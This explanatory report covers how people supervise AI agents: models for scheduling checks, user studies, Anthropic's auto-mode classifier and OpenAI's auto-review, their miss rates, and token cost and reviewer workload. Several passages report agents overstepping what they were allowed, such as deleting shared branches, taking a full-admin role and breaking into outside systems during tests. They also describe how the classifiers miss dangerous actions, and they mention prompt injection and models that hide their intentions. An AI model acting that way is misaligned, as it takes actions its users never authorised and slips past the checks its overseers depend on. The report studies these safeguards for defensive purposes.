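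Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent repeats the whole interval. They tested their version on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, by making forecasts from one set of data and comparing them with another. At every checking cost they tried, the interval with the lowest forecast cost also had the lowest actual cost. A program did the checking in these experiments, so the result supports the arithmetic but is little evidence about human reviewers.

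Silent errors can also leave a job with no clean checkpoint, a problem that Young's jobs did not face. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies computers whose data can become corrupted without warning. A machine keeps only a limited number of checkpoints, and if an error surfaces late enough, all of them may contain it, in which case the job cannot recover. In the paper's model, a separate verification step removes this risk but takes time to run. A person who approves faulty work creates a similar problem, because the agent can no longer safely return to the last approved state.

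### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The square-root rule treats all steps alike, but an agent may copy figures reliably and then struggle with a badly designed website. Zhou and colleagues built a model in which each step can have its own error rate and its own times. They based it on how eight people supervised existing agents on tasks such as booking travel, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet.

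Most people followed the same sequence. They *confirmed* whether the latest screen matched what they wanted. If it did not, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the history from the start to find the first wrong step. They *corrected* the agent by telling it what to do differently, then waited for it to *redo* the work from that point. All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Seven of the eight people disliked having to wait until the end to confirm anything.

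The model assumes that an error makes every later state wrong until someone corrects it, and that the person finds the error whenever they check. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and let V(i) be the least expected time needed to finish from there. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

T[i, j] = C_j + P_ij × V(j) + Σ F_im × (D_im + K_m + R_mj + V(m − 1)),

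where the sum runs over every step *m* from i + 1 to *j*. The symbols have these meanings:

- C_j is the time to confirm the state after step *j*.
- P_ij is the probability that every step from i + 1 to *j* is correct.
- F_im is the probability that the first error is at step *m*.
- D_im is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to *m*.
- K_m is the time to tell the agent how to correct step *m*.
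- R_mj is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.

If the check finds nothing wrong, the person continues from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, they inspect the steps up to it, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo the rest. They then have only *m* − 1 verified steps, because the redone steps could be wrong too. V(i) is the smallest value of T[i, j] over all possible *j*.

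A program can solve this by working backwards. After the final check nothing remains to be done, so for a task of *N* steps V(N) is 0. From step N − 1, the only possible next check is at *N*. If the last step is correct with probability *p*, the time from there satisfies

V(N − 1) = C + (1 − p) × (D + K + R + V(N − 1)),

because a failed attempt leaves the person back at step N − 1. Solving for V(N − 1) gives (C + (1 − p)(D + K + R))/p. From step N − 2, the program compares a check at N − 1 with one at *N*, keeps the cheaper, and then moves back another step. A 40-step task has 820 pairs of starting point and next check, which a computer can compare almost instantly. Zhou and colleagues leave the correction time *K* out of this calculation because every error needs correcting whenever it comes to light, so *K* cannot change the best schedule.

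One simulation used a 16-step task in which steps 6 to 9 were each correct 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the steps before them and 95% for those after. The best schedule placed checks closer together during steps 6 to 9. When all the steps were equally reliable, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step if reliability was 70% or less, and only one check, at the end, if it was 99%.

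For uniform steps, the square-root rule gives much the same check intervals as the full model. These simulations used 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one, so *r* is 13. At 99% reliability, the rule gives an interval of about 12 steps. For a 16-step task, that means either one check, with an expected overhead of about 27 seconds, or two, with about 28. The full model is therefore most useful when some steps are much riskier than others and somebody knows which ones.

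Those error rates are hard to obtain in practice. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and adjusting the estimate for each step after every success or failure. Users would then check an agent often on an unfamiliar task and less often as it succeeded. They did not test this with users.

### A study of 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent in three kinds of task: online shopping, image editing and the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled using the model and once with a check only at the end. Both attempts contained an error at the same point. A seventh trial had no error, so people would not always expect one.

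Tasks with the recommended checks took an average of 228.86 seconds, about 36 seconds (13.5%) less than the 264.70-second average for tasks with only a final check.

| Task | Steps | Error rate per step | Agent's time per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 12.5% | 20 s | 48 s (17.4%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 9% | 10 s | 17 s (7.5%) |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 7% | 10 s | 49 s (15.6%) |

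With more confirmations, people spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time on average because they only had to consider the latest steps. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. The drop in redo time mattered more because the agent's own work took up 78% of the time in the study and diagnosis only 9%.

The time saved depended heavily on where the error fell. The recommended checks cut total time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors. The final check finds a late error quickly anyway, so the earlier checks only add time. The average saving therefore partly reflects how the researchers distributed the errors. Early errors often come from a misunderstanding of the goal, according to Zhou and colleagues, so a person might catch some of them even sooner by reviewing the plan.

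Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the recommended checks, 7 preferred a final check and 2 had no preference. Only a minority felt that the extra checks disrupted their work. Some wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, than for filling a grocery cart. But agents often failed at the grocery cart too, so people may misjudge which tasks need supervision.

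The 13.5% figure may not apply to other agents, because the simulated agent got 7 to 12.5% of its steps wrong and the error rates of current agents are falling. At a 1% error rate, with the timings from the image-editing simulations, the square-root rule gives a check about every 12 steps. That is the full length of the image-editing task, so the only check would come at the end and there would be no saving. An agent with a low error rate would need a much longer task for intermediate checks to produce a saving.

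The experiment also never compared the recommended checks with approval of every step, so the evidence on that comparison comes from simulation. Zhou and colleagues simulated each task 5,000 times at a range of checking frequencies, placing the checks at random. Average completion time followed a U-shaped curve, because very few checks led to a lot of rework and very many took too much of the person's time. The model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. This suggests that when steps are alike, choosing a sensible number of checks matters much more than where they are placed.

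Another weakness is the assumption that a check always reveals an error. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. In two of these, it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake.

The best interval between checks is shorter when reviewers miss errors. Suppose a reviewer catches an error with probability *d* at each check, and an error missed at one check can be caught at the next. An error then spoils an average of k(1/d − 1/2) steps instead of k/2, and the best interval becomes √(c/(qr(1/d − 1/2))). For a reviewer who catches half of the errors, it falls from 16 steps to about 9 at an error rate of 1%. Such a reviewer should therefore check nearly twice as often, which is a problem if frequent requests caused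 the carelessness.

Checks can also make an agent's work worse. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, audits 13 tasks that succeeded without a fixed pattern of human intervention and failed with it. A language model judged that the person had stepped in too early in 7 cases and had given redundant or distracting input in the other 6, and it found no cases of misleading input. Premature intervention was the main problem in research tasks, and distraction was the main problem in coding tasks. The audit covers only tasks that got worse, so it cannot show whether intervention helped more often than it hurt, but it suggests that a badly timed check can do more harm than just delaying the work.

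Finally, the model counts only time, and it weights a second of waiting for the agent the same as a second of the person's attention. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs may care only about attention. In the running example, *r* would then exclude the agent's 5 seconds per repeated step and fall from about 10 to about 5, and the best interval at a 1% error rate would rise from 16 steps to about 22.

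Counting only time is a more serious problem when a mistake has consequences outside the task, such as when the agent emails the spreadsheet to the wrong company. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can cost money, embarrass people or expose private data. They suggest that future versions require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

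## The case for letting the agent run while software checks it

A person who approves only payments, deletions and other risky actions still has to be available when the agent reaches one. Supporters of automated checking would let software make most of those decisions too. People would set limits before the work starts, interrupt if they see it going wrong and review the result, while a program checks the individual steps. Anthropic's Claude Code has worked roughly this way by default for many customers since August 2026, in a setting called auto mode.

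### Isolation, undo and a final review

Supporters don't rely on the automated reviewer alone. Isolation and undo make some approvals unnecessary, and a person still reviews the finished work.

If an agent works in an isolated environment, such as a sandbox that holds only a copy of a project, nobody needs to approve its deletions. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

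Undo lets a person reverse a bad action instead of preventing it. Programmers usually keep their files under version control, which can restore earlier versions, so auto mode lets the agent edit most files in the project folder without any check. Version control can't restore changes that were never recorded, so before a command that would discard them, Claude Code looks for any and reports what it finds to the automated reviewer.

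Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by customers' agents. At that rate, three runs of a 40-step task would contain about one irreversible action in total. The figure is a rough estimate, because a Claude model classified the actions one at a time. Nearly half of the sampled actions also came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

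The final review is meant to catch mistakes that harm nobody but leave the result wrong. In programming, someone usually reads a pull request, which is a proposed change, before it joins the main project. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Software can also help with this review. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer examines every pull request. The company accepted that it would catch slightly fewer errors in order to keep it fast and limit false alarms, since engineers would otherwise bypass it.

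### What the automated reviewer sees

Many actions in auto mode never reach its automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written for particular actions, then allows look-ups and most edits in the working folder. The classifier judges the rest, such as shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

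The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple look-ups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, though a human reviewer would probably want both. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly agreed to it, and the classifier might accept that claim if it read it. Results can contain *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file to take control of an agent. A separate program scans results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

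Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it do worse on a set of cases in which agents had overstepped. With only the actions, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

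In the office task, the classifier couldn't detect that the agent had copied an invoice total wrongly, because it doesn't receive the invoice. It assesses whether the user authorised an action and what damage the action could do, but not the quality of the work. An automated reviewer of this kind therefore doesn't change how often a person should check for ordinary mistakes.

### What it blocks

The classifier checks an action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then the user's request. By default it blocks many actions, including sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying software to live systems, deleting data in bulk from cloud storage and disabling tests that protect security. Anthropic lets organisations name the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine work with them.

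Much of the classifier's job is to read requests narrowly. When a user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work on a project), the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier caught the agent trying to use a role with full administrative control.

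Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying. The classifier enforces such a limit until the user lifts it. A written rule that denies the action is safer, because the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message that set it when condensing a long conversation.

To save time, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

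| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this in return for fewer interruptions.

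When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session count. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 steps, or 125 runs of the office task. False alarms probably cluster, though, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's systems may block one routine action after another.

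### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode as a research preview, available first on its Team plan. In early June, Anthropic made it available as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on those three plans the following week.

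A later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* makes auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor, and doesn't limit this to particular plans. Since 6 November, if Anthropic's server can't check an action for a user who has turned off usage reporting, Claude Code asks the user or denies the action. Previously, it could fall back on a built-in classifier, and users can restore that behaviour.

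Some rules became looser over the same months. In March the classifier blocked an agent from adding changes directly to a project's main branch. By September it allowed this by default, although it still checked the changes for problems such as leaked passwords. It blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. But an agent that can write to the main branch doesn't need a pull request, so the final human review depends on branch protection or on the user adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask first.

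Anthropic went too far at least once. On 1 July it released a version in which the agent carried on if the user didn't answer its question within 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). It soon made the timeout optional (release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). A user who doesn't answer may only be away from the computer, which is when auto mode is supposed to be most useful.

### OpenAI's version, and the office task again

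OpenAI released auto-review, its automated reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's standing permissions stay the same.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. These proportions depend on the work and on how users configure the sandbox.

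If those rates held for the office task, about 3 of its 40 steps would go to the automated reviewer, and a person would have to answer a question in roughly one run out of 83. If each automated review takes 3 seconds, the reviews would add 9 seconds, and an error-free run with one human check at the end would take 5 minutes and 30 seconds. If software reviewed all 40 steps, the run would take 7 minutes and 21 seconds, which is still less than the 10 minutes a person needs alone and about half of the 14 minutes it takes when a person approves every step. The person would spend 2 minutes and 1 second on the task whether software reviewed 3 steps or all 40.

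The strongest practical argument for automated checking is that software can examine every step while the person spends no more time than a single check at the end would take. How useful those seconds are depends on how well the software judges the steps.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Supporters also argue that many users have already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, covered millions of interactions from before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%.

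Experienced users also interrupted more. The study measured interruptions per turn, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign that experienced users stop approving actions in advance and instead watch for trouble.

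That interpretation is plausible, but the rise from 5% to 9% is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Users who approve each action can refuse one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Letting the agent run may also make turns longer, with more actions in each, so interruptions per action could have stayed level or fallen. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default at the time steered new users towards approvals. Nearly all of this work was programming, where results are comparatively easy to test.

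The study also found that, as tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight. Auto mode reduces this oversight because it nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

Some users go further and remove the checks. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic's instructions reserve this mode for isolated environments, but the company doesn't report how many of those sessions were isolated. Other users write rules so broad that they have the same effect. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command that began with the word "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. For these users, an automated reviewer adds a check where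 they had almost none. Auto mode also ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on.

### Less harm and more work?

Anthropic's main evidence from real use compares sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, all from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged every session for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

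These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. That could happen if blocked attempts made harmless auto-mode sessions look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

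The users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. But auto-mode sessions may have run longer and had more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. The difference appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

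The productivity figure has the same weakness. Among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but the most active programmers may have adopted it first. More pull requests also give people more finished work to review, and the approach in this section depends on that review. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, but this is expected when prompts are removed and is little evidence of the quality of the work.

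Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people use it for longer. It supplied the data and the model that graded the sessions, and it chose the customers Vorwerck interviewed. The results are a reason to take automated review seriously, but an independent trial that assigned the mode at random would be much more convincing.

### Misses, shared blind spots and failed isolation

A 17% miss rate is high for a safeguard, and with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history.

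Later tests were more favourable, but auto mode still missed some dangerous actions. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, but he thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

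A miss matters only when the agent attempts something harmful. If it did so in one of every 1,000 office tasks, and the classifier missed 17% of those attempts, about one harmful action would get through in every 5,900 tasks. Someone who ran 20 tasks a day might not see one for most of a year, while a company with 1,000 such users would see three or four a day. The same classifier could therefore be good enough for that person but not for the company, depending on how bad the actions were.

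The reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent. Auto mode's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so if the agent also runs on Sonnet 5, the same model proposes actions and judges them. Supporters reply that the agent and the reviewer have different information and different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

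Anthropic's 17% figure already reflects some of the shared weaknesses, because it comes from actions that real Claude agents attempted. But the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so they leave out harmful actions that neither people nor models recognised as harmful. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overstepping actions, but those cases were synthetic, so the result is weaker evidence about the mistakes OpenAI's agents make in ordinary use.

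Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and auto mode could add little protection. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a malicious software package poses as a normal part of setting up a project, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

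He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which relies more on isolation. But isolation has also failed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in tests had broken into real outside systems. Auto-review is particularly weak here because it doesn't cover what an agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and they recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well. Supporters can answer that each layer covers some failures of the others, as long as no single mistake defeats them all.

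Anthropic's March report describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve each action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, as the Gusto engineer does by checking each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve messages to other people. Claude Code also lets users require a prompt for particular actions while auto mode is on, so the person in the office task could let the agent fill in the spreadsheet and still approve the email themselves.

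## How step size changes the number of steps, time, cost and errors

In the 40-step office task, the agent is assumed to take 5 seconds per step and a person 10 minutes for the whole job. Researchers have counted steps and timed agents on real software, and their figures show how much time small steps take before anyone checks them.

### How many steps a task takes

Most of these measurements use OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a desktop computer, such as changing a browser setting or filling in a spreadsheet. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the fewest actions a person would need for each task. Two graduate students listed the mouse and keyboard actions, compared their lists and carried them out to confirm that they worked. They also marked which actions a person could take in a row without looking at the screen again, such as clicking on a text field, typing and pressing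 Enter.

| Application | Fewest actions | Fewest looks at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Chrome (browser) | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 |

Grouping actions saves the most in a spreadsheet, where the cells stay in place while a person types. It saves less in a browser, where one click often opens a new page.

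The agents of 2025 were much slower than people. One took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues think a beginner could do in under 30 seconds. Another, Agent S2, took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. On average, Agent S2 spent less than 2% of its time clicking and typing. It spent most of the rest on calls to a large model, which planned each step and then judged whether it had worked.

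Abhyankar and colleagues' conclusion that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary overstates what they measured. They divided the best agent's success rate (41.4%) by its scores on an efficiency scale (15.6% and 9.6%). That scale penalises both extra steps and steps spent on tasks that fail, so the ratios aren't counts of extra steps.

A person could easily have stopped some of the waste. One agent, told to make Bing the default search engine, planned the right click but kept clicking on the wrong part of the screen for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Someone who stopped it after ten steps would have saved nearly half of that time and money.

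Agents have since become much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed 56 combinations of model and settings on 50 representative OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra, set to reason only briefly, averaged 90 seconds and about 6 steps per task. It scored 90.8%, compared with 72.4% for people on the full benchmark. Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, reached a similar score but took 444 seconds per task.

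On longer tasks, agents gain an advantage in speed but not in reliability. *OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 professional tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that agents made about 318 tool calls per task and that the best one fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues later ran Astra on 52 of the tasks. At a high reasoning setting, it averaged 15 minutes and 51 steps per task and scored 75%, with credit for partly finished work. Its average time was about a sixth of the human median, but it includes tasks the agent got wrong, which someone would still have to finish.

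### One action at a time

Astra usually sends several actions together and takes a screenshot only after the last one, so each batch counts as one step. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran Astra with a rule that required a new screenshot after every action.

| Average per task | Batches of actions | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Individual actions | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Time | 127 s | 183 s |
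| Score | 91.6% | 91.6% |

Working one action at a time more than doubled the number of steps but added only 44% to the time, because each step took about 11 seconds, compared with 18 for a batch. The agent also needed fewer actions, perhaps because it could see the result of each before choosing the next. Its score didn't improve, but a small gain or loss could have gone unnoticed, since Astra's score varied by about 2 points across five runs at a lower reasoning setting.

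Human approval would widen the time gap. At the running example's rates, with 2.7 seconds of reading for each action, the average task would take about 7 minutes and 27 seconds if a person approved every single action, and 4 minutes and 36 seconds if they approved every batch. This assumes that people can judge a batch of clicks before seeing what the first one does, which is harder than judging one click.

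These timings also suggest that 5 seconds per step is optimistic for the office task. At 11 seconds per step, the agent would need over 7 minutes for its 40 steps. With a check at every tenth step, the task would then take about 10 minutes, the same as doing it by hand, but the person would spend less than 3 minutes on it.

A script can put many more actions into a step. The closest timed comparison here is between two versions of Kimi K3. One wrote a single block of code per turn, which could contain several clicks and keystrokes, and the other could make several separate calls per turn. The version with separate calls was faster at low reasoning effort (150 seconds against 177) and at maximum effort (444 against 606), but slower at high effort (358 against 305). Both versions can combine actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much time a script saves over making one call at a time.

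At high effort, the version that wrote code carried out an average of 114 actions in about 9 steps, so a reviewer who approved each step would have been approving almost 13 actions at once.

Making each step faster doesn't always make the task faster. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returned screenshots almost immediately, which cut the computer's part of each task from about 13 seconds to less than 1. But Astra's tasks took 99 seconds instead of 90, because screenshots now arrived before programs had responded. A window the agent had just opened might be missing, and the agent had to look again. Spending less time on reasoning can also make tasks slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that had failed.

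### What the agent rereads

Every time an agent chooses an action, the model normally rereads the whole history of the task. Suppose each step adds *h* tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The model reads *h* tokens at the first step, 2h at the second, and so on. Over *n* steps it reads

h + 2h + … + nh = h × n(n + 1)/2.

An agent that rereads its whole history at every step reads a total of 820,000 tokens over 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each. If it does the same work in 10 steps of 4,000 tokens, it reads 220,000. The final history is 40,000 tokens long in both cases, but the agent reads almost four times as much with the smaller steps.

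Large steps save even more if the agent doesn't have to read the intermediate results. In the travel-budget example, an agent that makes the 20 look-ups one at a time, rereading all the earlier results each time, reads the equivalent of 210 look-ups, or between 10,500 and 21,000 items. With a script, it reads only the two or three results it needs.

Abhyankar and colleagues observed this growth in GTA1, another agent from 2025, whose accumulated cost rose roughly with the square of the number of steps. Over 39 tasks, its planning model cost about $175 for reading and $82 for writing, even though writing a token cost four times as much as reading one. GTA1 made at least four plans for each step, so it read the history at least four times for each step. At its price of $2 per million tokens read, the 40 small steps in the calculation above would cost $1.64 and the 10 large ones 44 cents. Reading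 also takes time, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

Caching reduces this cost. The company running the model stores its work on the part of the history that hasn't changed, so the model has to process only the new text in full. If reading a stored token costs a fraction *f* of the normal price, the total is equivalent to reading

nh + f × h × n(n − 1)/2

tokens at full price. If *f* is one tenth, this comes to 118,000 tokens for the 40 small steps and 58,000 for the 10 large ones. The small steps then cost about twice as much instead of almost four times. If stored text were free, the two would cost the same to read.

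Caching saves work only while the start of the history stays the same. If the agent's software shortens old messages, the model has to reprocess everything after the change. A cache that expires while the agent waits for a person's approval saves nothing at the next step. Caching also doesn't reduce how much the model writes, and Astra wrote 24% more when it worked one action at a time.

Another remedy is to give the model less of the history to read. Kimi K3's software kept only the current screenshot and the two before it, and condensed earlier steps into text. If the history stays below a fixed length, the total amount the model reads grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. But the agent may lose a detail it needs later.

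The choice of model can affect cost more than the size of the steps does. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low reasoning effort, achieved the same score in the same time as Astra at its highest setting. It took more than twice as many steps but cost 11 cents per task, compared with 71 cents for Astra.

### How many agents one person can supervise

While one agent runs, its supervisor can check another. Robotics researchers have long had measures for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, roughly how long it can work usefully without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that term for the number of robots one person can operate at once.

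For AI agents, let *N* be the time an agent runs between checks and *C* the time a check takes. Each agent needs *C* seconds of attention in every N + C seconds, so one person can look after

(N + C)/C = N/C + 1

agents. In the office task, an agent that stops after every step runs for 5 seconds and then needs 16 seconds of checking. One person can supervise 5/16 + 1, or about 1.3 such agents. If the agents stop after every tenth step, the figure is 50/40 + 1 = 2.25.

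A supervisor with a fan-out above 1 can still finish fewer tasks than they would by hand. Checking every step takes them 640 seconds per task, so they can finish at most 5.6 tasks an hour however many agents they have, compared with 6 by hand. Checking after every tenth step raises the limit to about 22.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that agents never need attention at the same time. When two finish together, one has to wait. When switching between agents, the supervisor also has to remember what each one was doing. If this added 10 seconds to every check, fan-out would fall from 1.3 to about 1.2 with a check at every step, and from 2.25 to 2 with a check at every tenth step. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that a new model gives more accurate estimates than the common ones based on neglect time.

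### A company that doubled its output

Companies face the same limit when programmers use agents to write code and colleagues review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

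Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

The company made up the difference mainly with AI review. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

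Many reviewers had more pull requests to read, and the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the reviews the company gave up had caught little. But these measures miss security holes, unnoticed faults and hard-to-maintain code, so the harm may appear later.

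The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it had no spending limits on the tools and a lot of new code. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times in each developer's output to AI, not the full doubling. Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is wider but doesn't affect every project. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers found AI reviews helpful, but that those who used them had no less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared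 when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have accounted for most of it.

### Errors over many steps

Smaller steps might still be worth the extra time if they prevented errors. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 40-step task then succeeds 67% of the time when *p* is 99%, and 96% of the time when *p* is 99.9%.

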